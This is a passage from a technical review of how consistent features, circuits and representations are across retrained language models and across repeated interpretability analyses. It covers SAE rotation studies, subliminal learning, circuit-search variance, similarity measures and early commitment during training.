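McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied this method to nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds, and to a transformer with about 104,000 parameters. The small transformer reads a sequence of brackets and outputs each bracket's type, its nesting depth and whether the sequence is still valid. McCann trained five seeds of it with the same frozen input and output weights, and another five that shared no weights.

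The study began with a puzzle about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Each feature in an SAE has an encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. McCann trained an SAE on the model from each seed and compared decoder directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the small transformer, at least 98% of features at the later sites matched a feature from another seed with a cosine above 0.5. In the middle layers of Pythia, the figure was at least 99%, and the best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93.

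But an SAE trained on one seed usually failed on another. McCann measured this by explained variance,

EV = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x is an activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction and x̄ is the average vector. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the average scores 0. In the small transformer, the score for another seed was negative at every internal site, and with a larger dictionary it fell as low as −6.56. In Pythia, the average ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative from the third layer onward.

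McCann then fitted one rotation for each pair of models at each site and applied the same SAE to the rotated activations. In the small transformer, this brought the score to within 0.025 of the SAE's score on its own seed. Scores for the independent seeds also rose, from between −1.53 and −0.58 to between 0.965 and 0.987. In Pythia, scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

The rotations were large and showed no sign of structure. The distance ‖R − I‖ would be zero if the two models already used the same coordinates, and it averages about √(2d) for random rotations in d dimensions. For Pythia's 512 dimensions, that average is 32.00, and McCann measured 31.99. The angles through which R turns different planes also matched those of random rotations. Theus and colleagues had also found roughly uniform angles when they fitted rotations to transformer weights.

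The coordinates also changed within a single run. An SAE transferred between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a Pythia run scored −0.86 on the other step's activations, and 0.73 after rotation. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the study, McCann calls this result the most doubtful part of the study because it covers only one layer of one model.

From all this, McCann concludes that trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream.

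### Whether the rotation shows shared features

High reconstruction scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. McCann also gave the small transformer's SAE random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The SAE reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, so matching these statistics is evidently enough for a high score. A rotation could therefore restore most of the score by aligning the directions of greatest variance, even if individual features did not correspond. A rotation fitted only to the covariances, without pairing the two models' activations on each token, would be a good control, but McCann does not report one.

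Comparing the activity of individual features is a better test, because it checks whether the same feature responds to the same tokens in both seeds. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two seeds was at most 0.075 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterward, depending on the layer. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%. This is evidence of shared structure, since lining up variances alone probably would not make features respond to the same tokens. But at most layers, more than half of the features still had correlations no higher than 0.5. McCann describes the remaining difference as small, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

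Evidence that the models have the same features has to come from how well the points match after rotation, not from how random the rotations look. Fitting a rotation between two unrelated clouds of points would also give a random-looking R.

The paper also does not solve its opening puzzle. If one model's features are a randomly rotated copy of another's, their decoder directions should match after the rotation but not before it. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04, and the best match among 4,096 random directions would average only about 0.16. McCann found average cosines above 0.9 without any rotation. Saying that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame does not explain the match, because each decoder has to write in its own model's frame. One possible cause is that the SAEs all started from the same random weights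 and their decoder directions moved little during training. The match would then come from the SAEs rather than the language models, and varying the SAE seed would help to test this.

McCann does not report testing the rotations on a separate batch of text, but overfitting probably had little effect. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, and the 65,536 tokens that McCann describes using for Pythia supply more than 33 million measurements. A larger gap is that a good fit on ordinary text is weak evidence that the rotation also matches directions rarely active on such text, which could include those involved in unusual or unsafe behavior.

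The causal evidence is less favorable. For the small transformer with shared input and output weights, McCann aligned the seeds by every known symmetry, including a rotation, and used one seed to predict the damage from removing each of ten components in another. The predictions correlated with the actual damage at only 0.52 to 0.69, against a target of 0.99 set in advance. Ten components are too few for a precise estimate, but exact copies would have met the target. The seeds' outputs were nevertheless almost identical. McCann's explanation is that different weights can produce equivalent activations. If so, the models differ by more than a change of coordinates, at least in how they divide computation among components.

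### What happened to the steering vectors

Steering tests a direction by its effect on the model. McCann built steering vectors from one seed of the small transformer and added them, unchanged, to other seeds with the same input and output weights. The results fell into three groups:

- A vector that changed the reported nesting depth transferred cleanly. At one strength, its effect in other seeds was 1.02 times its effect in the original. The shared output weights fix the direction for depth, so it had little freedom to rotate.
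- A vector that made the model less likely to report an invalid sequence transferred partly and needed about four times the strength to have the same effect.
- A vector related to closing brackets had what McCann calls an inverted effect. At low strength it did nothing in its own seed but reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points in the others.

In Pythia, where the seeds share no weights, McCann tested vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. All three changed other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original seed's, and McCann classed them all as inverted.

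"Inverted" is misleading here. McCann measured the change in Pythia's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and so cannot show the direction of a change. A sentiment vector that made text more negative instead of more positive could have the same score as one that produced nonsense. The results show that the vectors disrupted other models more, not that they had the opposite effect. A random rotation would also be unlikely to reverse a vector, since it would leave the vector nearly perpendicular to its intended direction.

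McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before adding it to the other model. The paper's abstract describes steering vectors as transferring after a rotation, but the paper reports no such experiment, and the post lists the improvement from rotating as a prediction. Sweeney did transform steering vectors successfully, but between a model and an artificially relabelled copy of itself. The correct map was therefore known and the models were certain to match, neither of which can be assumed for two independent runs.

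### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, test how alike two runs are without fitting a map between them. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, and the researchers filter out any mention of the trait. A "student" model trained on this data can still acquire the trait. Cloud and colleagues found that this happened mainly when both models came from the same base model.

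A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose both models start from weights θ₀ and the teacher's training moves it by a small amount δ. On any input, its outputs change by about Jδ, where J describes how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. If the student learns to copy the teacher's outputs by gradient descent on the squared error, its first step is in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

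δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖²,

which cannot be negative. To a first approximation, then, copying the teacher on any input never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the effects of initial weights and data order using Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They gave teacher models a preference for an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control and by how much it typically rose in those cases.

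| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Sharing initial weights therefore helps but is not necessary. It mattered less in a second model family, OLMo, where the median rise was 2.1 points for models that shared initial weights but not training data, and 3.4 points for models that shared training data but not initial weights. The medians include only students that beat every control, so they overstate the typical effect, especially in the lower rows.

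Other studies also find that transfer between different models is usually weaker, but they disagree about whether it occurs at all. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. Another copy of Qwen trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model acquired only a small preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that letter-counting ability did not transfer to a different base model, whose accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Traits seem to transfer more widely through ordinary language than through numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between models is possible when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

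The training method also affects the result. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained every weight of a Pythia model, so LoRA is not always necessary.

A change of coordinates alone would not stop a student from acquiring the teacher's trait. If the student were an exact copy of the teacher's starting model with its units reordered or its residual stream rotated, it would give the same outputs as the original. Plain gradient descent on the same data would change its weights in the same way, only in the new coordinates, so the student would acquire the trait equally well. If separately trained Pythia models differed only in this way, transfer between them should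 have been about as strong as transfer within one model.

The weaker transfer is therefore evidence that the runs differ by more than a change of coordinates. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that they might differ in accidental links, such as one between owls and numbers. A preference for owls slightly changes which numbers a model produces, and a student model trained on those numbers can learn about owls from them only if it has the same link. Training on ordinary text gives models little reason to form the same link, so the link depends heavily on the starting weights. Two runs could share all their useful features and still differ in many such links, and an alignment fitted to the useful features would not reveal these differences.

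## Does the variation lie in the model or in the measuring tool?

The three views differ on what a retrained model has in common with the original. Researchers test this by looking for a feature or circuit from one model in the other. If they don't find it, the retrained model may really lack it. But the interpretability method may also be partly random and give different results when run twice on the same model, or the test for a match may be so strict that it misses real ones. A test that is too loose can find matches between models that have little in common.

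### Measuring the same model twice

To separate variation caused by the method from variation between models, researchers can apply the method several times to one model, then apply it to several retrained models, and compare how much the results vary in each case. The same logic applies to comparing training recipes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, reran one recipe, changing only the seed, to see how much the scores varied. It likens this to measuring one object twice before claiming that two objects differ in length.

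Suppose the quantity of interest is how far a model's accuracy falls when a researcher disables a circuit. If the method's errors are unrelated to the differences between models, then

variance across retrained models = variance due to the models + variance due to the method.

Suppose repeated measurements on one model have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and single measurements on retrained models have one of 6. The variance due to the models is then 36 − 25 = 11, which is a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If the retrained models instead had a standard deviation of 20, the standard deviation due to the models would be about 19 points. Without the repeated measurements, researchers could not tell how much of the spread came from the models.

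Many studies report the overlap between two sets of features or components instead of a single number. The overlap between two results from the same model gives a ceiling, the most overlap to expect from two different models. These studies also need a floor, such as the overlap with a network that has random weights. Comparing two models usually requires an alignment map, and errors in the map lower the overlap. Researchers can check for such errors by fitting a map to a copy of the model whose units they have reordered.

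Some measurements, such as attention patterns on fixed prompts, come directly from the model and don't need to be repeated on the same model. The variation between attention heads across fifty retrains therefore cannot come from a randomly trained tool, although it still depends on the prompts and the measure of similarity. Sparse autoencoders and automated circuit searches can add much more variation of their own.

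### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

An SAE starts from random weights, so it has its own seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same Pythia model with 160 million parameters, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had about 33,000 features. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

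Adding more seeds helped only a little. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features still had a clear meaning, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases.

These percentages depend on how researchers build the SAE. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had described SAE training as robust to the seed after comparing two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with high overlap used smaller dictionaries and a different activation function from their own TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each token.

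SAEs can also look too consistent. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped another team find good matches between SAEs from neighboring layers. This makes it more likely that McCann's SAEs also matched because they shared starting weights, since SAEs with independent seeds agree much less even when trained on the same model.

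Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that fail to recur. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the SAEs' initial weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% remained unstable.

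Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing the stable features damaged both the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones. This held even though they removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable features being active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words, while stable ones responded more often to phrases and grammatical roles.

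An unstable feature need not be noise, because two SAEs can describe the same region of activation space with different directions. Suppose one SAE has four features along perpendicular axes, and another has these four instead:

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1).

Each of these vectors has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every original axis, so none counts as a match, even though the two sets span the same four-dimensional space.

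Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by the unstable features of one SAE also accounted well for the unstable features of others. A classifier trained to recognize unstable features by their direction in one SAE worked about as well on another. However, the shared region is large, with an effective dimension roughly 60% that of the full space, so it provides little information about any particular feature.

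Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in almost every run, but a direction learned in the plane reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time. A shared region can therefore produce unstable features, although they acknowledge it may not explain all of them.

As a baseline, SAEs were also trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, which is evidence that the trained model's stable features reflect something it learned. Automatically written descriptions of features could still score well on the random network, so a high-scoring description is weak evidence that a feature will recur.

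### Whether a correct decomposition exists

Decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations also gives results that vary with the seed. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of two vectors u and v, and aims for only a few pieces to matter on any given input. They ran the decomposition again with another seed and found the closest match for each piece. The average cosine similarity between matches was 0.48 for u and 0.52 for v, compared with about 0.13 before training.

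The average for whole pieces was only 0.28, mostly because the cosine between two pieces is the cosine for u multiplied by the cosine for v. Two pieces that have a cosine of 0.7 on both vectors have a cosine of only 0.49 overall, so a threshold of 0.7 is much stricter for pieces than for vectors.

The measuring tool's training objective matters too. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. The average best match between seeds was 0.81 when the transcoders learned to reproduce each MLP's output and 0.44 when they learned to preserve the model's final predictions. The language model was the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the tool.

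Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Neural networks have many good solutions, and a trained network may have many descriptions that are equally faithful to how it computes. The researchers therefore value consistency between seeds less than faithfulness. If they are right, two analyses of one model can produce different lists of features without either being wrong, so a changed list is poor evidence that retraining changed the model.

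### Circuits that change between searches

Automated circuit searches treat a model as a graph in which the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and each edge carries the output of one node to another. EAP-IG, a widely used method, compares an ordinary prompt with an altered one that calls for a different answer. It estimates how much each edge contributes to the change in the model's output and keeps the edges with the highest scores.

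The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges found in both divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found an average of 0.56 across three tasks and three fixed models when they repeatedly resampled the prompts given to EAP-IG. With newly generated prompts, the average was 0.79. The lower figure may be partly due to resampling with replacement, which typically leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others.

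Some of these circuits matched the model too poorly to reveal much about it. In one task, a Llama model had to complete a sentence with the right name, and two settings of the method produced circuits of six and seven edges that shared only two. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so the differences between them are evidence about the search but provide little evidence about how the model chooses a name.

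ACDC, another method, removes edges one at a time and restores those whose removal changes the model's output by more than a set amount. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), changing only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer produces substantially different circuits.

Better methods can reduce this noise. EAP-IG moves the input gradually from the altered prompt to the ordinary one, then multiplies the total change in an activation by the output's average sensitivity to it. This can mislead if the activation changes mostly where the output is insensitive. Suppose the activation changes by 0 in the first step and 1 in the second, and the sensitivities are 10 and 1. EAP-IG gives 1 × 5.5 = 5.5, but multiplying step by step gives 0 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 1. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) used the step-by-step calculation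 and found circuits at least as stable as those from EAP-IG when it resampled the prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) achieved an average Jaccard index of 0.973 across 40 seeds in image classifiers. Stable results make real differences between models easier to detect, though a method can also be consistently wrong.

### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits can differ even when the model performs the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a design close to the one above, but they compared types of input instead of retrained models. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data. In each of five Pythia models of different sizes, they ran ACDC three times for each band and three times for a mixture, producing 75 circuits.

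In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two circuits from different bands. The low overlap between bands is therefore not strong evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for rare and common words, because circuits from the same band overlap almost as little. The gap between the two averages was detectable in every model but never larger than 0.032.

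Tests of what the circuits do support the same conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a core of edges found for all bands and added the edges found for only one. This improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the original band. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance. However, the circuits were not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with common words were right 71.7% of the time on rare words, while circuits found with rare words were right 92.1% of the time on common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the common-word circuits being smaller.

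They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six of these models, direct tests had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

A model can also use several mechanisms for what looks like one task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found two groups of sentence templates for which GPT-2's subject-verb agreement circuits had almost no edges in common. Low overlap alone does not show that the mechanisms differ, but *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested transfer between circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. Some circuits worked only on their own variant of a task, and others worked on every variant. In one case, a circuit for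 problems with three operands also handled problems with two, but the two-operand circuit did not handle problems with three. Comparisons of retrained models should therefore use the same prompts throughout, or researchers may attribute differences caused by wording to the models.

Results can be more stable at a coarser level. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits found with two prompt samples had average Jaccard indices of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks. The steering vectors built from those circuits had average cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97 and nearly the same effect on the model, because each vector averages over many features and depends little on any one edge.

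A coarse description can also make the test too easy. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined circuits for six tasks in five language models. Circuits made up of whole heads and MLPs were consistent across a task's examples, and the components that appeared in at least half of the examples typically made up 88.6% of each example's circuit. But disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than disabling another task's circuit. Finding such a circuit again in a retrained model would be weak evidence that both models solve the task in the same way, since many of its components may be necessary for almost any task.

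Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem, as they were specific to a task but shared few neurons across its examples. Disabling a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than disabling another task's, but the commonly used neurons typically made up only 3.9% of the circuit for each example. The choice of method also had a large effect. Among circuits of heads and MLPs, those found by two methods for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while those found by EAP-IG for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

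### When measures of similarity disagree

Researchers can avoid choosing features or circuits by comparing how two models arrange the same inputs. One measure, nearest-neighbor overlap, finds the k inputs whose activations are closest to those of each input i and averages the share that both models have in common:

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of neighbors in models A and B. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead uses all pairs of inputs at once. After subtracting the average activation vector, let K be the table of dot products between the vectors for every pair of inputs. Then

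CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖),

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖² = ⟨K, K⟩. If each activation is a single number, CKA is simply the squared correlation between the two models.

The two measures can give opposite answers. In this example, three models place eight inputs along a line, and k = 1:

| Model | Positions of inputs 1 to 8 | Neighbor overlap with A | CKA with A |
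|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 3, 4, 100, 101, 103, 104 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 3, 1, 4, 100, 103, 101, 104 | 0 | 0.999 |
| C | 0, 1, 100, 101, 3, 4, 103, 104 | 1 | 0.004 |

Model B keeps A's two large groups but changes every input's nearest neighbor, while model C keeps every nearest neighbor but splits up the groups. Which model is more like A depends on what someone wants to transfer. A probe that separates inputs 1 to 4 from inputs 5 to 8 at position 50 works in B but misclassifies half the inputs in C. A method that labels each input by its nearest neighbor in A would work unchanged in C but not in B.

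The choice of measure is central to the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. Their evidence was that nearest-neighbor overlap between representations increased with capability.

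Three studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about what structure models share. Gröger and colleagues corrected similarity scores for chance and found that neighbor overlap still increased with model size, but the trend in CKA largely disappeared. They concluded that models share only local neighborhoods. Koepke and colleagues found that overlap collapsed when they used many more inputs, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. The third study compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs, and found evidence of shared global structure.

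Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these conclusions differ largely because the studies used different criteria. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. Agreement on all distances is stronger than agreement on nearest neighbors, because distances determine nearest neighbors but not the reverse. Neither matching neighbors nor matching spanning trees guarantees the other, so the criteria form a lattice rather than a single ranking. The Platonic hypothesis is that models agree on all distances, which is near the top of the lattice, but the evidence for it concerns only nearest neighbors, which is near the bottom.

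Shi and colleagues traced each of the later conclusions partly to its method:

- With m inputs, pairing them at random gives an expected neighbor overlap of k/(m − 1) for every model. The expected CKA is higher for models that spread their activations over more directions. With 1,001 inputs, it is 0.05 if both models effectively use 50 directions and 0.2 if they use 200. Correcting the highest score over many layers can therefore penalize some models more than others. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85.
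- The ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.001% of a million. A larger set therefore tests much finer distinctions, and the overlap stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to the number of inputs.
- A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor. Such links made up about 88% of those that the models' trees shared, so comparing trees mostly repeated the comparison of nearest neighbors.

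This debate is only partly relevant to random seeds, because it concerns models that differ in architecture, size and data. Shi and colleagues also studied separate runs of a linear autoencoder, which turns an input x into a representation Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. For any invertible matrix V, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. But V can stretch the representation as well as rotate it, which changes the distances between the representations of different inputs.

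According to one theorem, two runs trained by gradient flow from independent starting weights almost surely end with a CKA below 1, however much data they have. With weight decay, the best solutions all have the same distances. Tests in linear autoencoders confirmed the main predictions, but tests in trained networks that don't meet the theorem's assumptions contradicted several.

A CKA below 1 therefore does not prove that two runs compute different functions. The symmetry between an attention head's queries and keys can also lower the queries' CKA by stretching them, even between exact symmetry copies.

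### A causal test on retrained models

Predicting the effect of an intervention would be a better test than comparing lists of edges or similarity scores. A researcher could find a circuit in one model, measure how much disabling it impairs a behavior, and predict the same effect in retrained models. Repeating the search on the original model would show how much the effect varies because of the method alone. Disabling random components, and the circuit for another task, would show how much impairment to expect from a circuit with no special role in the behavior. Barez and colleagues recommend similar checks for SAE features, testing whether disabling a feature removes the behavior, whether activating it produces the behavior, and whether its effects are specific.

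A researcher can make the prediction in two ways. One is to search for the circuit again in each retrained model. If disabling it then has the predicted effect, that supports the view that separate runs learn the same functions. The other is to locate the circuit with an alignment map instead of a new search, which tests whether the models differ only by a change of coordinates. If the new search succeeds but the map fails, the models may implement the same algorithm with different internal layouts, or the map may be inaccurate. If both fail in the retrained models while repeated searches on the original agree, the runs probably use different mechanisms.

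None of these circuit studies tested models retrained from new seeds, but doing so would not take much compute. The PolyPythias collection already includes models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to find 75 circuits, or roughly ten GPU-hours per circuit. At that rate, three searches on each of ten seeds would take about 300 GPU-hours.

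## When the choice is made and whether it can be controlled

Differences between runs are easier to manage if training settles them early and developers can predict or control the outcome. A developer could then check a run after a small part of its training, or start every retraining run from a checkpoint saved after the choice is made. If the choice stays open until late in training, or nobody can influence it, each retrained model needs a new examination.

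In the two-weight network, the choice between the two minima is made well before most of the fall in the loss. With λ = 0.1 and a start at u = 0.01, subtracting 0.02 from both weights at the start would send the run to the negative minimum instead of the positive one. After about 0.8 units of time, u has doubled, and from then on the same subtraction is too small to reverse the sign. The product u² doesn't reach half its final value until time 5.1.

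### Branching a run

Researchers find this point in larger networks by copying a partly trained network and letting the copies finish training separately. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers for k steps, made two copies of each, and trained each copy to the end with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They measured the barrier between the two sets of final weights using error instead of loss, and called the network stable from step k if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

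Copies made at the very start almost always ended far apart, and their worst mixtures did no better than random guessing, except in one small network for handwritten digits. Copies made later stayed connected. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 became stable after 1.5% of training and ResNet-20 after 3%. On ImageNet, Inception-v3 became stable after 16% and ResNet-50 after 20%. These figures are based on test error. When error was measured on training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step tested.

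Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the result by itself. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full length, with a restarted learning rate schedule, no matter how late they had branched off. The results did not change, so they depended on the state of the network when it was copied.

The experiment shows when a run commits to a region of low loss, but not to which mechanism. Runs from different seeds can commit to different solutions equally early.

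### How small a change is enough

In the branching experiment, the copies receive different noise at every remaining step, so the experiment cannot show how large a disturbance must be to produce a barrier between them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) changed one copy once, then trained both on identical batches with all other randomness removed. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier by the end. Equally small changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, produced any barrier.

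Reordering the units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies probably differ in function, not just in the order of their units. Pairs with higher barriers also had less similar activations, measured by a version of CKA, which supports this conclusion. But a better alignment might lower the barriers.

Training was less sensitive to tiny changes at the start with larger batches, a shallower and wider network, or a longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate gradually rises. Combining the wider network with the longer warm-up lowered the barriers further but did not remove them. None of the recipes tested made the outcome independent of those tiny changes.

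Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, so models fine-tuned from the same network usually share most of the choices made during pretraining. But longer pretraining did not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also made the larger language model OLMo less stable when they fine-tuned it on math problems. They suggest that a model may become brittle by fitting its pretraining data too closely, but they did not test this.

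### Predicting the outcome from the starting weights

In a simple enough network, we can predict part of the outcome from the starting weights alone. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons that learns addition modulo 23, a task with 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies and ends with only one.

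To see how one frequency wins, consider a neuron that squares its input. At frequency k, its input from the numbers a and b is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where w = 2πk/23 and φ is the phase of its incoming weights. Squaring this produces, among other terms,

2 cos(wa + φ) cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a − b)).

The first term on the right depends only on the sum. The neuron's outgoing weight for answer c is proportional to cos(wc + ψ), which matches this term at the correct answer if ψ = 2φ. A frequency therefore has an advantage if it starts strong and with phases that nearly satisfy this condition. He and colleagues proved that, under gradient flow from small starting weights, the frequency with the best combination of initial strength and phase alignment grows exponentially faster than the others. They observed the same specialization in networks with ReLU units.

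This predicts which neuron will learn which frequency, but in these networks a different assignment only relabels the neurons. The 512 neurons together learned all 11 frequencies, so the solution as a whole did not depend on the seed. For networks that learn only some of the frequencies, a useful prediction would have to identify which ones the whole network will learn.

### A threshold for when structure appears

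*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) proposes a way to detect when a network's activations begin to form distinct groups. It uses a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the activations as several overlapping round clusters. Each cluster has its own center, but all share a precision β, the inverse of their variance, so a larger β means tighter clusters. The mixture model is a passive probe, meaning it learns from the activations without affecting the network.

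The threshold is easiest to derive with two clusters and activations z that vary along a line, with mean zero and variance σ². Suppose both centers start at the mean, then move one to ε and the other to −ε. Apart from a constant, the probe's loss is

L(ε) = βε²/2 − E[log cosh(βzε)],

where E is the average over the activations. The first term is the cost of moving the centers away from the mean, and the second is the benefit of having a center on each side. For small x, log cosh(x) is about x²/2, which gives

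L(ε) ≈ (β/2)(1 − βσ²)ε².

If βσ² is less than 1, separating the centers raises the loss, so they stay together. If it is greater than 1, separating them lowers the loss and they move apart. With activations in many dimensions, this happens first along the direction of greatest variance, so the threshold is

β_c = 1/λ_max(Cov z),

where Cov z is the covariance matrix of the activations and λ_max, its largest eigenvalue, is the variance in that direction. Yang derives the same threshold for any number K of clusters. Moving all the centers together always raises the loss, while separating them along a direction with variance σ² has curvature (β/K)(1 − βσ²). If the largest variance is 4, for example, the centers separate once β exceeds 0.25, which is when the clusters' own variance falls below 4. Near the threshold, their separation follows the pitchfork equation.

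This true bifurcation takes place in the probe rather than the network, and crossing the threshold is weak evidence that the network has formed a concept. The threshold depends only on how widely the activations spread, so a single stretched cloud of activations with no separate groups can also cross it. In the Pythia model that Yang studied, the activations were so stretched that a probe attached directly to them started beyond the threshold.

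### Ranking features early in training

Yang therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), training them for 20,000 steps on activations from one layer of a frozen Pythia model. Yang scored each of an SAE's 2,048 features by its purity, the share of the 100 tokens that activated it most that belong to the most common part of speech among them. A feature that responds only to nouns has a purity of 1, while 100 random tokens have a purity of about 0.22.

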